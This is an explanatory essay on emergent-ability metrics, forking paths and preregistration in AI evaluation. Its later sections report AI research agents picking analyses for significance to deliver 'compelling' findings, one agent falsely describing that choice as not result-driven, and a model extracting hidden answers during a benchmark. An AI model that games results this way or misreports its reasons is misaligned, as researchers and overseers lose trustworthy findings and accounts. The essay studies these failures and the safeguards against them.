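The 2024 paper also found that the Brier score did not restore predictability, even though it is continuous and had removed jumps in the 2023 paper. For each question, this score sums the squared differences between the probabilities a model gives to the options and the correct values, which are 1 for the right option and 0 for the others, so lower is better. A model that puts all its confidence in one of four options at random scores 0 when it is right and 2 when it is wrong, averaging 1.5. If it learns to give each option 25%, its score improves to 0.75, even though it is no better at identifying the right option.

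Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found this kind of hollow improvement in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models and compared each one's benchmark scores with its training loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. On MMLU and three other hard benchmarks, accuracy stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell below about 2.2. The threshold remained when they also scored two of these benchmarks with continuous metrics. The Brier score began to improve earlier, but until the loss reached the threshold it was no better than 0.75, the score of a model that gives each of four options 25%. The early improvement reflected a change in the models' confidence, which is a different construct from knowledge.

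Du and colleagues also changed the question by redefining an emergent ability as one that is absent in models with higher loss and present in models with lower loss. Under this definition the ability need not arrive suddenly, and in their data accuracy climbed gradually once loss fell below the threshold. Their result therefore supports the claim that earlier scores don't predict when improvement will start, but it is weaker support for a sudden jump.

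### Where the dispute stands

More recent experiments have found abrupt changes that smooth metrics do not remove, though mostly in small models. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds of small models that differed only in size and random starting point, then tested whether they could add longer numbers than they had seen in training. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, those that had largely learned the skill and those that had not, and the groups remained visible under a continuous measure of error. As size increased, the share of successful models rose gradually.

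Given this finding, the number of training runs is another choice of aggregation. Researchers who train one model at each size may see a jump because one run failed and the next succeeded. Averaging many runs at each size would produce a smoother curve. Zhao and colleagues found a similar split when they partly reset a half-billion-parameter language model and retrained it on a mixture that included MMLU questions, repeating the process 80 times. Some versions scored near 0% because they had not learned to answer in the multiple-choice format, while others reached at least the 25% expected from guessing. A model three times the size consistently reached at least 25%.

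In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for a cause inside small language models as they learned simple tasks such as repeating a sequence. The probability of the correct next token stayed very low for much of training and then rose sharply. This probability is a continuous metric on a single token, so p^L cannot explain the jump. The jump coincided with changes in the model's attention patterns, which determine what earlier text it draws on. When the researchers copied the new patterns into a version of the model saved just before the jump, that version gained much of the ability. But these jumps happened during the training of a single model, whereas the original dispute was about jumps between models of different sizes. Baherwani and colleagues found that larger models learned the tasks earlier on average.

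In late 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* still described the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proposes that a claim of emergence is stronger if it holds across different metrics, prompts and subsets of the data, and if there is evidence of a mechanism. Baherwani and colleagues have evidence of a mechanism for a few simple skills in models far smaller than those people use. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that forecasting how models will do on particular tasks remains difficult even with carefully constructed metrics.

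### Did the smoother metric correct the finding?

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey, asks whether an ability should still count as emergent if it appears suddenly under a pass-or-fail metric but gradually under a finer one. The answer depends on the original claim. Exact-match scores did rise steeply with model size, and gradual improvement in edit distance doesn't refute that, because edit distance measures how close an answer is to the correct one, not whether it is right. It therefore doesn't measure what matters to someone who needs correct answers.

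Other claims did need correcting. Some people had taken a score of zero to mean that small models could not do arithmetic at all, but the larger test showed that they sometimes could. This is the most straightforward correction in the dispute, because Schaeffer and colleagues kept the original metric and only estimated it better. Using edit distance corrected a different mistake. Some had inferred from a steep exact-match curve that something must have changed abruptly inside the models, but smooth improvement can produce the same curve, so the curve alone was never good evidence of an abrupt change. Evidence from inside the models, such as that of Baherwani and colleagues, addresses that question more directly.

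For safety work, it makes sense to report both metrics. In the ten-token example, a model that gets 70% of tokens right gets 2.8% of answers entirely right, and one that gets 90% of tokens right gets 34.9%. An evaluator who switched to edit distance would correctly report a steady improvement from three errors per answer to one. But if each entirely correct answer were a working piece of malicious code, the improved model would produce about twelve times as many.

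## Choosing a metric after seeing the results

Exact match and edit distance are both reasonable ways to score the same answers. Suppose an evaluator computes both and finds that a new version of a model clearly beats the old one on edit distance but not on exact match. The evaluator reports edit distance because it gives credit for partial progress. That is a good reason, but if the results had been reversed, the evaluator could have reported exact match because users need correct answers, which is also a good reason. This result-dependent choice makes the improvement weaker evidence than it appears.

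### The garden of forking paths

Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, explained how such choices can mislead an honest researcher who runs only one analysis. Their argument concerns the p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect. Researchers often call a result significant when its p-value is below 5%, which should limit false positives to 5% of studies with no real effect. The argument that this limit fails has six steps.

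1. The 5% refers to imagined repeats of the study, each with fresh data and no real effect.
2. It holds only if the researcher would carry out the same analysis in every repeat.
3. The research hypothesis rarely dictates the whole analysis. Several measures, comparisons and exclusion rules would fit it equally well.
4. The researcher settles these details after looking at the data, and other data would have suggested other details.
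5. In some repeats where the published analysis would have found nothing, the researcher would therefore have run a different one and found something.
6. The true false positive rate is above 5%, even though the researcher ran one analysis and was not hunting for a result.

One of Gelman and Loken's examples is a study by the psychologists Beall and Tracy, who reported that women at peak fertility were three times more likely to wear red or pink. A difference for red alone or pink alone would also have fitted their theory. They counted days 6 to 14 of the menstrual cycle as peak fertility and compared them with all other days. Another team's study on a similar topic, published in the same journal that year, compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25 and left out the rest. Beall and Tracy replied that they had set out to test one specific hypothesis. Gelman and Loken believed them, but pointed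 out that the hypothesis did not determine which colors, days or exclusions to use.

The fourth step is the easiest to dispute because it is a claim about what someone would have done with data that never existed. Gelman and Loken admit that this may seem unfair, but they answer that a p-value also depends on data that never existed, so anyone who relies on one has to consider what the researcher would have done with such data. A researcher can insist that the analysis would have been the same. Gelman and Loken find this implausible when nobody wrote the rules down beforehand and other teams in the field use different ones, though these facts don't prove that the analysis would have changed.

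A researcher can also admit to choosing the metric after seeing the results, and argue that a paper should report what the data showed. Gelman and Loken are somewhat sympathetic to this view. But the p-value then loses its meaning, and readers have to judge the finding by its size, precision and prior plausibility. That may be enough for large effects. If a model's score on 500 tasks rises from 20% to 80%, almost any sensible metric will show an improvement, but a gain of two points may appear on one metric and not on another.

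In the forking paths Gelman and Loken describe, the researcher may run only one analysis, and the hypothesis may predate the data. This distinguishes forking paths from p-hacking, in which a researcher runs several analyses and reports the one with the best result, and from hypothesizing after the results are known, in which a researcher finds a pattern and presents it as if it had been the prediction from the start. In *Forking paths come from choices in data processing and also from choices in analysis* (2018), Gelman adds that the problem is the same whether the choice is made in cleaning the data or in analyzing them, so exclusion rules count as much as scoring rules. The choice need not involve the main result. Rubin's 2017 paper on forking paths describes a researcher who drops a questionnaire item if it fits poorly with the other items in that sample. With another sample, the researcher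 might have kept the item and so used a different metric.

When researchers openly report many analyses, readers can correct for the number. One task in *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026), a set of tests for AI research assistants, describes a supervisor who wants to publish one significant result, with a p-value of 0.031, and suppress 11 other experiments. If all 12 are reported, readers can apply the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. This lowers the threshold to 0.0042, so the result is no longer significant. A researcher who runs only one analysis, but chooses it after seeing the data, cannot give readers such a number because the alternatives were never run.

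### How often the best of several metrics misleads

Suppose two models are equally good, and an evaluator compares them on five independent metrics, testing each at the 5% level. The formula for repeated attacks on a model also gives the chance that at least one of the five metrics shows a significant difference:

1 − 0.95^5 = 22.6%

An evaluator who reports whichever metric gives the strongest result will have a false positive rate more than four times the nominal 5%.

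Metrics calculated from the same runs are rarely independent. A model that scores well on exact match by chance usually scores well on edit distance too, so false positives tend to cluster in fewer studies. The rates below assume that the five test statistics follow a normal distribution and that every pair has the same correlation.

| Correlation between each pair of test statistics | Chance of at least one false positive among five |
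|---|---|
| 0 | 22.6% |
| 0.5 | About 18% |
| 0.9 | About 10% |
| 1 | 5% |

Even five metrics that nearly always agree double the error rate.

An evaluator can raise the false positive rate without picking the best metric every time. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) gives a formula for the false positive rate of someone who has six independent outcomes, picks the most significant one 80% of the time and otherwise picks at random. The rate is 22%, compared with 26% for someone who always picks the most significant outcome.

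The risk of a false positive grows when researchers have freedom in other choices besides the metric. In *False-positive psychology* (2011), Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn simulated the effect of freedom in how psychologists collect, analyze and report data. When they combined four questionable practices, about 60% of simulated studies of nonexistent effects gave a significant result, according to *False False Positive Psychology* (2021), a critical blog post about the paper. Simmons and colleagues thought even this might be conservative, since real researchers might use more than four.

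It would take 18 independent tests at the 5% significance level to reach a 60% chance of at least one false positive. Four practices can reach that rate because researchers can combine them in many ways, and even four yes-or-no decisions allow 16 different analyses. The simulations show how much this flexibility can raise the false-positive rate, but not how often psychologists use it.

### Cheap experiments and reused tests

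*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) shows how much such choices can change a result about language models. The experiment concerned anchoring, in which people's estimates shift towards a number they have just seen. Vaccaro combined nine models, three background prompts, three anchor distances, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers to produce 2,430 versions of the experiment. On the index Vaccaro used, zero means no anchoring and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The results ranged from strongly negative, meaning estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1.

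A researcher could choose among these versions to report human-like anchoring, no anchoring, or the reverse. They could even report that three models from different companies all showed the effect, which would look like a robustness check even if the three had been selected from nine.

However, only the outlier rule is a choice of metric in the narrow sense. The other choices change the model, the prompt or the question, and models may differ in how much they anchor, so much of the spread could reflect real differences between situations. If so, the problem is that a claim such as "language models show anchoring" doesn't specify the quantity being estimated.

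Vaccaro argues that the temptation is greater in AI research because another attempt costs so little. To try another version of an experiment, psychologists have to recruit and pay more participants, while an AI researcher needs seconds and a few cents. Experiments on how AI agents behave are cheap to rerun and leave the researcher many choices. Ordinary benchmarks are also cheap to rerun, but their fixed questions and scoring rules leave less to choose. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) found that language models asked to analyze data gave different output from one run to the next under identical settings, so a researcher may get a more welcome answer just by repeating the analysis.

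Critics also benefit when experiments are easy to rerun, because they can repeat published ones. The code for the final version lets them reproduce that version, but it doesn't show which prompts, models and scoring rules the researcher tried and dropped.

The same problem arises when developers keep one metric and test many systems on it. Suppose a developer tries 100 versions of a model on the same 500 tasks, and every version would solve 60% of the wider population of similar tasks. If chance affects each version's score independently, the best score will be about 65.5% on average. The winning score therefore overestimates accuracy on the wider population, even though the developer did nothing unusual. Related versions tend to succeed on the same tasks, so the gain from luck is usually smaller, but it grows with the number of versions.

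Repeated use of one dataset can produce overfitting (fitting the chance features of that dataset) even when each step looks sound. Dwork and colleagues developed the theory of this in 2015, and *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) summarizes it. People who choose a metric or a model after seeing the results use the same data to make the choice and to justify it.

### Research agents that choose their own metrics

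AI systems now make many of these choices. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that carry out research projects and write papers about them. They invented a classification task with two equally justified metrics, then corrupted some of the test labels so that one metric or the other would come out lower. A system that chose its metric based on the results would have switched to whichever scored higher.

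Neither system chose its metric based on the results. Agent Laboratory's choice depended on which metric the instructions listed first. With one order, it reported only the first metric in all 20 runs, regardless of which metric the corruption had lowered. With the other order, it usually reported both. The AI Scientist v2 often reported both but sometimes replaced them with measures nobody had asked for. Such arbitrary choices make results hard to compare, but they don't raise the false positive rate if the system would have made the same choice whatever the data showed.

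The systems did, however, use test results to choose which experiment to pursue or report, which amounts to reusing the test set. Luo and colleagues gave each system sets of five candidate experiments, then reversed the test scores so that the candidate with the worst training and validation results had the best test result. Agent Laboratory then chose that candidate in 10% of trials, up from 1%, and The AI Scientist v2 chose it in 49%, up from zero.

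Readers of the finished paper would probably not notice that the metric was chosen after seeing the results. Luo and colleagues asked another AI model to detect four kinds of flaw, including metric misuse, in projects, half of which were flawed. The model was right 51% of the time from the paper alone, which is about chance, and 74% when it also had the logs and code.

More recent agents do choose by results, at least when a user asks for something impressive. Gunsilius and colleagues simulated trials of a job-support program that had no effect. Each dataset had 2,000 participants and nine outcomes, such as earnings and psychological distress, measured at two dates. The researchers asked agents for a "compelling, defensible finding". OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna reported a significant effect in 98% of the datasets and GPT-6.1-Sol in 88%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in 74% and Claude Opus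 5.5 in 54%.

Testing each outcome at each date takes 18 tests. Even if no two false positives occurred in the same dataset, these tests could yield a false positive in at most 90% of datasets. Luna's 98% suggests that it also used other choices the researchers had left open, such as which participants to include.

In another experiment, Gunsilius and colleagues gave Luna real data from a well-known study of minimum wages and fast-food jobs and asked for the most statistically compelling finding. Luna had to choose a metric for employment, such as total headcount or full-time equivalents. Over thousands of reruns on parts of the data, it chose each option between 2 and 12.6 times as often when that option gave the most significant result as when it did not. It did not choose by significance alone, since it picked one sensible default 39% of the time even when another measure would have given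 a more significant result.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 showed no such pattern on these data. In one run it refused to report the smallest of about 30 p-values because that "would overstate the evidence". Claude sometimes recognized the dataset, but the finding held when the researchers disguised it. Yet the same model had reported significant effects in 74% of the datasets that contained none, so good behavior on one task doesn't reliably predict good behavior on another.

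An agent's account of its own reasons is also unreliable. Given data on immigration and support for welfare, Luna ran the same analysis on six measures of support. It described this in its log as a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision", then chose the measure with "the clearest negative estimate". When the researchers reran Luna on parts of the data, it chose that measure and analysis 2.4 times as often when they gave a significant result as it did overall.

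These experiments are the most direct evidence for Gelman and Loken's fourth step, because Gunsilius and colleagues could reset an agent, give it different data, and count how often its choice changed. Nobody can do that with a human researcher. However, the experiments put some pressure on the agents by asking for a compelling result, and they concern economic and social data, not AI benchmarks.

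### Reporting every version

One remedy is a multiverse analysis, in which researchers run every reasonable combination of choices and report all the results. A specification curve arranges these results from lowest to highest and shows the choices behind each one, so readers can see whether a conclusion holds throughout or depends on a single choice, such as an exclusion rule.

Something similar can happen when several teams analyze the same data independently. Bertran and colleagues cite a study in which 29 teams examined whether soccer referees gave more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty found significant evidence that they did, and nine did not. Bertran and colleagues then had AI models carry out nearly 5,000 analyses of three datasets, including one from METR's first experiment on developer productivity. They fixed the estimand for each dataset and used another AI model to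 screen out unsound work.

The analyses still reached different conclusions, partly because of the instructions given to the AI analyst. Some instructions described the hypothesis as implausible, while others encouraged the analyst to search for support, as in p-hacking. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis differed between these two groups by 34 to 66 percentage points, with the largest gap on METR's data. Describing the hypothesis as plausible instead of implausible had only a modest effect. The AI auditor rejected more than half of the analyses produced under instructions to search for support, but the remaining ones still tended to support the hypothesis.

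The main objection to a multiverse is that its versions are not all equally defensible. Researchers have to decide which ones are reasonable, and they can do that after seeing the results too. A curve also gives each version the same weight, so the overall result depends on how finely the researchers divide each choice. Someone who lists ten ways to exclude crashed runs and one way to count them will make exclusion look like the consensus. Some versions don't belong on the same curve. For example, METR's three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol measure different things, and their average would measure none of them.

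A multiverse analysis is most useful when the researchers fix the estimand first and give a reason for each version. In a preregistration template for AI experiments, Vaccaro suggests that they also commit in advance to the list of versions and a rule for combining them.

Even a fair multiverse analysis can fail to reveal that an analysis was chosen for its result. In the immigration example, Gunsilius and colleagues compared Luna's result with 811 analyses that agents had considered in other runs, and about 12% had an estimate at least as strongly negative. Luna's result was unremarkable by that standard, but Luna had picked it partly for its significance, and choosing a result that way can make its p-value too low even when the result is typical of the reasonable analyses.

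Gunsilius and colleagues offer a correction for agents. They rerun the agent on many smaller samples of the data, estimate how much more often it picks an analysis when that analysis looks significant, and raise the p-value accordingly. In the simulated trials, this cut Luna's false positive rate from 98% to 5.1% but also made real effects harder to detect. When the job-support program raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, a test of employment chosen in advance detected an effect 79% of the time, while the corrected test did so about half the time.

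A simpler solution is to test the metric on new data. When Gunsilius and colleagues applied the analyses that agents had chosen to fresh datasets with no real effects, the false positive rate was between 4.1% and 5.9%. The tests were sound, and the problem was choosing and testing an analysis on the same data. An evaluator who finds a promising metric in one set of results can likewise keep its definition fixed and try it on another set. This is often easy with AI models, but the new set usually needs new tasks as well as new runs, because a metric may favor one model only because of the tasks the test happens to contain.

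Developers can also prevent an agent from choosing its own metric. In *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026), an agent that improved machine-learning systems could change the training settings but not the evaluation criteria. This stopped it from switching to a metric that made its results look better. However, it never assessed whether the metric it was given was a good one, and people had to check between runs whether it was raising the score at the expense of what they wanted.

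## Preregistration and departures from the plan

Researchers who preregister a study fix their hypotheses, metrics and analyses before they see the data, which helps guard against choosing a metric by its results. For an AI evaluation, the plan would name the tasks, the judge, the exclusion rule, the aggregation and the pass threshold. If the developer with the 100 runs had preregistered that crashed runs count as failures, readers could see that the 75% came from a different rule.

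Before anyone collects data for a registered report, researchers submit the plan to a journal, reviewers criticize it, and the journal commits to publishing the results, so the researchers don't need an impressive result to get published. Reviewers can also ask about crashed runs before anyone knows which answer would help. Vaccaro cites evidence that preregistered studies report smaller effects and more null results than other studies. This is consistent with plans reducing false positives, though careful researchers may also be more likely to preregister.

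A preregistered plan doesn't forbid other analyses. The blog post *Preregistration is a floor, not a ceiling* (2024) argues that Alexander Fleming could have followed such a plan and kept looking at his cultures, in response to some people's worry that preregistering would have made him miss penicillin. Researchers may also depart from a plan that turns out to be faulty, and supporters often call preregistration "a plan, not a prison". But this freedom also lets researchers depart from the plan for a bad reason and claim a good one.

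### When a deviation improves the test

Lakens (2024), in *When and How to Deviate From a Preregistration*, argues that researchers should judge a deviation by its effect on the severity of the test and the validity of the inference. Severity is how likely the test was to expose the claim as false if it were false, and validity is whether the result supports the researcher's conclusion. A deviation can lower or raise severity, and it can also raise validity.

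Suppose a developer plans to show that a new model resists attacks better than the old one, then finds that the automatic judge misses most successful attacks in languages other than English. Switching to a better judge makes the test more severe, because a false claim of improvement is more likely to fail. If the developer instead changes the judge because the new model did badly, the test becomes less severe, even if the second judge is as accurate as the first, because a false claim gets a second chance to pass.

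Lakens lists five kinds of reason for deviating, and an AI evaluator could meet any of them.

| Reason | Example | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Unforeseen event | A company withdraws the model acting as judge after it has scored 300 of 500 answers | Rescore all 500 with one new judge |
| Error in the plan | The plan treats a higher score as better, but the metric counts mistakes | Reverse the direction |
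| Missing information | The plan has no rule for refusals | Choose a rule and show the results under the others |
| Violation of an untested assumption | The planned test assumes that two models' scores vary equally, but one model's vary far more | Use a test that doesn't need the assumption |
| False auxiliary hypothesis (a background belief on which the test depends) | The evaluator took for granted that the model couldn't see the expected answers, but it found some | Repair the tasks and rerun them |

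Some departures from the plan leave the evaluator much more freedom than others. An error in the plan often has only one sensible correction. In the preregistration for *What Is This Memory Useful For?* (2026), a study of memory in AI agents, the researchers wrote −½ where they meant +½. They left the plan unedited and reported that one check had failed only because of the sign. If a plan has no rule for refusals, the evaluator has several reasonable options and may already know which model refused more often when choosing among them.

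The timing of a change matters too. *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026), a study of decision-making under uncertainty that tested language models, added two models and replaced its main explanatory variable before there were any confirmatory data, and recorded these changes as amendments. It separately listed three simplifications made during the study. In one, the researchers sorted questions into two categories instead of using the planned continuous score, because they had not collected the confidence ratings it required. The confirmatory results could not have influenced the amendments, but readers have to take more on trust with the simplifications.

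### How often researchers deviate without saying so

Readers can weigh a deviation only if they know about it. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, checked the first articles in the journal *Psychological Science* to earn a preregistration badge, all published between 2015 and 2017. Of the 38 plans they found, they excluded four because they could not tell which document was the final plan and seven because the plans lacked basic details such as the statistical analysis. They compared the other 27 with the published studies.

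- Two studies followed the plan completely.
- One study deviated and disclosed every deviation.
- Twenty-four studies had at least one deviation that the article did not fully disclose.

Twelve studies had undisclosed changes to the exclusion rules and 13 had undisclosed changes to the analysis. Claesen and colleagues counted doubtful cases as following the plan, so vague wording doesn't explain these numbers. However, the sample is small and comes from one journal's early days of preregistration. The counts also don't show how many deviations altered a conclusion, and some deviations were trivial, such as testing 81 children instead of 80.

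Evidence from other fields suggests that departures from preregistered plans are widespread. Association for Psychological Science's *When Things Don’t Go According to Plan* describes an analysis of 459 preregistered studies in which more than half of the articles added or omitted hypotheses. Rubin (2025), in *Preregistration Does Not Improve the Transparent Evaluation of Severity*, cites reviews that found deviations in 84% of neuroscience articles and undisclosed deviations in 65% of gambling studies.

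The psychologists Willroth and Atherton designed a standard table to make deviations easier to disclose in articles. Each deviation gets its own row, where researchers classify what they changed and why. A separate part covers "unregistered steps", which are decisions the plan left open. They also surveyed 34 journal editors. On average, the editors said that disclosed deviations would not harm their view of a manuscript but undisclosed ones would harm it badly. If editors act as they say, disclosing deviations carries little risk for researchers.

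When a metric changes, the most useful disclosure is the result under the old one. One of the studies that Claesen and colleagues examined excluded four people for a reason not in the plan, but reported that including them would not have changed any result. *VeeReview* (2026) studied whether AI coding agents match each stage of building software with a suitable check. The researchers planned to score three such pairs, but later split one into two. To recover the original metric, they recombined the halves in two ways, first accepting a match in either half and then requiring a match in both. They had also replaced the planned statistical analysis, but later restored it as the main result.

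### Rubin's objection

Rubin argues that disclosure is not enough. If researchers may deviate from the plan to keep a test valid, the plan no longer shows how severe the test was, as the philosopher Deborah Mayo defines severity.

1. Severity in this sense depends on the whole procedure, including what the researcher would do with other data. A procedure with a false positive rate of 5% can support claims with a severity of at least 95%.
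2. A plan helps readers to find the false positive rate because it lists the tests. If a researcher plans three independent tests and reports only the significant one, readers can calculate that the rate was about 14%, which lowers the minimum severity to 86%.
3. Researchers who treat the plan as adjustable will change the test if the sample reveals a problem. Someone who planned Student's t-test, which assumes that two groups vary equally, will use Welch's t-test if they don't.
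4. Over many imagined repeats, the procedure therefore contains both tests, even though the researcher only ever wants a valid answer. Rubin holds that the extra test raises the false positive rate.
5. Other samples would reveal other problems, and nobody can list them all. The number of tests, k, in the formula 1 − (1 − 0.05)^k is therefore unknown.
6. The false positive rate and the severity are unknown too, just as they would be without a plan.

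The conclusion applies even to a study that followed its plan exactly, if the researcher would have deviated with different data. Rubin argues that counting only the test actually run does not avoid this problem, because some samples would not suit that test either. If the researcher had to use it anyway, it would sometimes be invalid, and if the researcher could switch, the choice of test would again depend on the data.

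Rubin accepts that a plan shows how severely a claim was tested if researchers treat the plan as fixed, but thinks this suits work such as factory quality control, where people know their process well. Running a long-used benchmark with fixed tasks and scoring code is fairly similar. Researchers running a new test of AI agents don't know their process that well, as METR found when GPT-5.6 Sol began extracting hidden answers.

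Rubin also argues that preregistration is irrelevant to severity as the philosopher Karl Popper defined it. Popper's measure is the probability of the evidence given the hypothesis and background knowledge, divided by its probability given the background knowledge alone. If these are 90% and 10%, the ratio is 9, whether the researcher looked at one result or at fifty. Popper relied on criticism by other scientists to deal with bias. This defense works best for a theory that predicts something surprising. A claim that one model beats another by two points usually has no such theory behind it. The main rival explanation is chance, and critics can't judge how easily chance could have produced the result without knowing what else the evaluator tried.

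### What survives of the objection

Lakens proposed that other researchers can judge a deviation by asking how many defensible analyses were available and what results they give. Rubin replies that this doesn't solve the problem, because each new sample could call for an analysis that nobody had considered.

Mayo (2026), in *Preregistration has a socio-epistemological and a logical rationale*, makes two points that bear on the dispute, although the paper was not a reply to Rubin. The first is that the purpose of preregistration is severity, so a choice that depends on the data is acceptable if the test remains severe. For example, police who search an entire DNA database choose their suspect by looking at the data, but a match is still strong evidence if false matches are rare enough. The number of comparisons therefore doesn't determine how severe a test was. The second is that preregistration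 has a social function, because it lets other people check for bias and criticize particular decisions.

The weakest part of Rubin's argument is the fourth step. The formula with k gives the chance that at least one of k independent tests is significant, which fits a researcher who would accept any of them. It doesn't fit one who runs a single test on each sample and chooses it for a reason unrelated to the result. Suppose there is no real effect, and an evaluator uses the planned test in 80% of samples and a substitute in the other 20%. If each test has a 5% false positive rate in the samples where the evaluator uses it, the overall rate is

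0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 5% = 5%

The substitute sometimes finds a false positive that the planned test would have missed, but it also misses some that the planned test would have found. Now suppose the evaluator uses the substitute only when the planned test is not significant. If the tests are independent, the rate is

5% + 0.95 × 5% = 9.75%

*"Post" Pre-Analysis Plans* (2025) likewise distinguishes deviations that depend on whether the planned result was significant from kinds that don't distort inference. The trigger for the deviation is what matters, but readers often can't tell what it was, so Rubin's objection keeps some force. Rubin discusses a researcher who replaces an analysis with one that fits the data better and also gives a more significant result. According to earlier work by Mayo and the statistician David Cox, the result needs a correction if the researcher chose the new analysis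 for its significance, but not if they chose it for its better fit. Readers would therefore have to know the researcher's motive to tell whether a correction is needed.

A plan lets an evaluator revise an analysis and still limit false positives. If the evaluator accepts a claim only when it passes both the planned and revised analyses, the false positive rate can't exceed that of the planned analysis alone. This holds however the evaluator chose the revision, because a second requirement can only remove claims. Without a plan, no analysis is fixed in advance to set this limit. The safeguard works only if the planned analysis is valid. If the planned judge was badly wrong, passing its test means little, and the evaluator needs to try the new judge on new data. Rubin is therefore right that a plan open to deviations doesn't provide an exact error rate, but it still gives readers more information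 than no plan.

Researchers can also reduce deviations by writing exceptions into the plan. In the study of agent memory, one statistical model failed to produce a stable answer in some earlier parts of the work, so the researchers used the substitute they had registered. Because the plan specified both the substitute and when to use it, the switch was part of the procedure, and anyone could simulate the procedure's error rate.

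### A template for experiments with AI agents

Vaccaro's template adapts preregistration to experiments on the behavior of AI agents. Researchers record the exact version of each model, the settings, the limits on tokens and retries, and the full text of every prompt. They name the primary outcome, the statistical test and the rule for interpreting its result. If another model acts as judge, they also fix its version and prompt, and decide what to do if judges disagree or refuse to answer.

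The template also requires a rule for handling refusals, responses blocked by a filter, and responses that software can't read. The researcher can exclude these cases, retry them, fill in an estimated value, or count them as a separate category. As with crashed runs, the choice can change the reported rate.

Researchers must also describe their pilot runs, including how many prompts and models they tried and whether early results shaped the hypotheses. Registering the best-performing of 15 prompts is not necessarily wrong, but readers should know that the other 14 were tried.

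Researchers sometimes need to adapt a study while running it, so the template allows staged plans with decision rules written in advance. In Vaccaro's example, if accuracy in the pilot is below 20%, the researchers lengthen the context by 500 tokens, and if it is above 90%, they switch to harder questions from a backup set. Researchers can still deviate in other ways if they disclose and justify the changes, which leaves the template open to Rubin's objection.

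The economists Horton, Filippas and Manning doubt that preregistration is worthwhile for experiments like these. When one costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, they write, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be." They think preregistration works for traditional experiments because high costs already discourage researchers from trying many versions. Vaccaro replies that a plan is more necessary when experiments are cheap, because nothing else limits how many versions researchers try. Researchers can also redo a meta-analysis of existing studies at almost no cost, and preregistering these reviews is now widely accepted.

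Horton and colleagues have a stronger case if skeptics take advantage of the low cost and try new prompts and models themselves. These trials can test a finding more thoroughly than a plan for one experiment can, but only if someone runs them, whereas with preregistration the researcher is responsible for the work.

Another problem is that these experiments are cheap enough for a researcher to run in full before registering them. In Vaccaro's template, researchers declare that they have not begun collecting data, but they can lie. Cheating is harder when the plan is to test the claim on a model that doesn't exist yet. Thomas and colleagues did this in a 2026 study, confirming their results on the first eligible model released after they registered the plan.

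### When any deviation removes every claim

In late 2026, Xu and Chen followed an unusually strict preregistered plan for four studies of harnesses (*What Does a Harness Repair?*, 2026). A harness is everything around a model that affects its score, such as prompts, token limits, retry rules and the software that reads its answers.

The work began with an automated search for a better harness around a small model. The search reported an improvement that held up on new questions. Audits then found that the original harness had produced no readable answers to any of 556 questions, so the gain came from making answers readable. The software had also been sending the model the correct answers. Repeating the experiment could not have revealed this fault, because every run contained it.

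In the first two studies, Xu and Chen inserted six known faults into evaluations, one at a time, and checked whether the distorted result would reappear on new questions. It did in 9 of the 20 cases they could evaluate, although in 7 of those the design fixed the quantity they measured. Preregistration has a similar limit, because researchers can follow a plan perfectly and still get a wrong answer if the metric in the plan is faulty.

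In the fourth study, Xu and Chen tested whether a search that uses mostly one kind of answer produces harnesses that neglect the other kind. They used two small models and two sets of questions, one of true-or-false claims and one from a prediction market. They first ran a pilot under a rule that its results would not change the hypotheses. They broke this rule by adding a comparison after the pilot and relaxing one of its requirements, so that a score could fall by up to five points instead of having to rise. They made these changes before registering the plan, disclosed them, and kept the pilot data out of the main study. A reader who saw only the final plan would have thought the added comparison was as independent of the data as the others.

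Xu and Chen registered the plan on November 3, 2026. If they recorded any deviation from it, every claim in the study would become "descriptive only", meaning they could report the estimates but not say that a claim had met its criterion. The plan also allowed one change of graphics card before the main evaluations. They used this exception when the machine they had named stayed unavailable, so the change did not count as a deviation.

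The researchers departed from the plan in a minor way. The plan required them to compute a digital fingerprint of every request they would send to the models, and to record the lists of fingerprints in their code repository before the first evaluation. They saved each request and its fingerprint before sending it, but did not add the lists to the repository in time. They disclosed this beforehand as a change that affected no request or analysis, and did not log it as a deviation.

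After reading the results, Xu and Chen had Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, review the analysis report. The review found that the missing lists were a deviation under their own rule. They agreed, recorded the deviation on November 7 and reran the analysis. All 8,426 numbers stayed the same, but the 12 claims became descriptive, including five that had met their criteria. In one comparison, a model had recognized 74.9% of true claims with harnesses from a balanced search, and 57.6% with harnesses from a search in which only a fifth of the claims were true. Xu and Chen still report this difference but draw no formal conclusion from it.

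They acknowledge that they adopted the stricter reading after they knew the results. That would be a serious concern if the change had let them keep a claim that would otherwise have failed, but they lost five claims because of it.

Their rule also avoids the problem that Rubin describes. If a deviation can only remove claims, it can't push the false positive rate above the planned rate, however many deviations other samples might have prompted. But the rule treats a late list of fingerprints as harshly as a new metric, which gives researchers a reason to call a change something other than a deviation. A milder rule could downgrade only the claims that a deviation might have affected. Someone would then have to decide which claims those were, probably after seeing the results, unless the plan had already sorted the likely deviations by their consequences.

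## Changing the main outcome of a clinical trial

Xu and Chen's study was cheap, so they could give up every claim because a list of fingerprints was late. A large clinical trial can run for years and cost tens of millions of dollars. During that time, results from other trials, better measurements, or far fewer patients falling ill than expected may make the primary outcome (the one measure that decides the trial's main question) unsuitable. Medical researchers have therefore argued for decades about when they may change it.

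### Evans's test of independence

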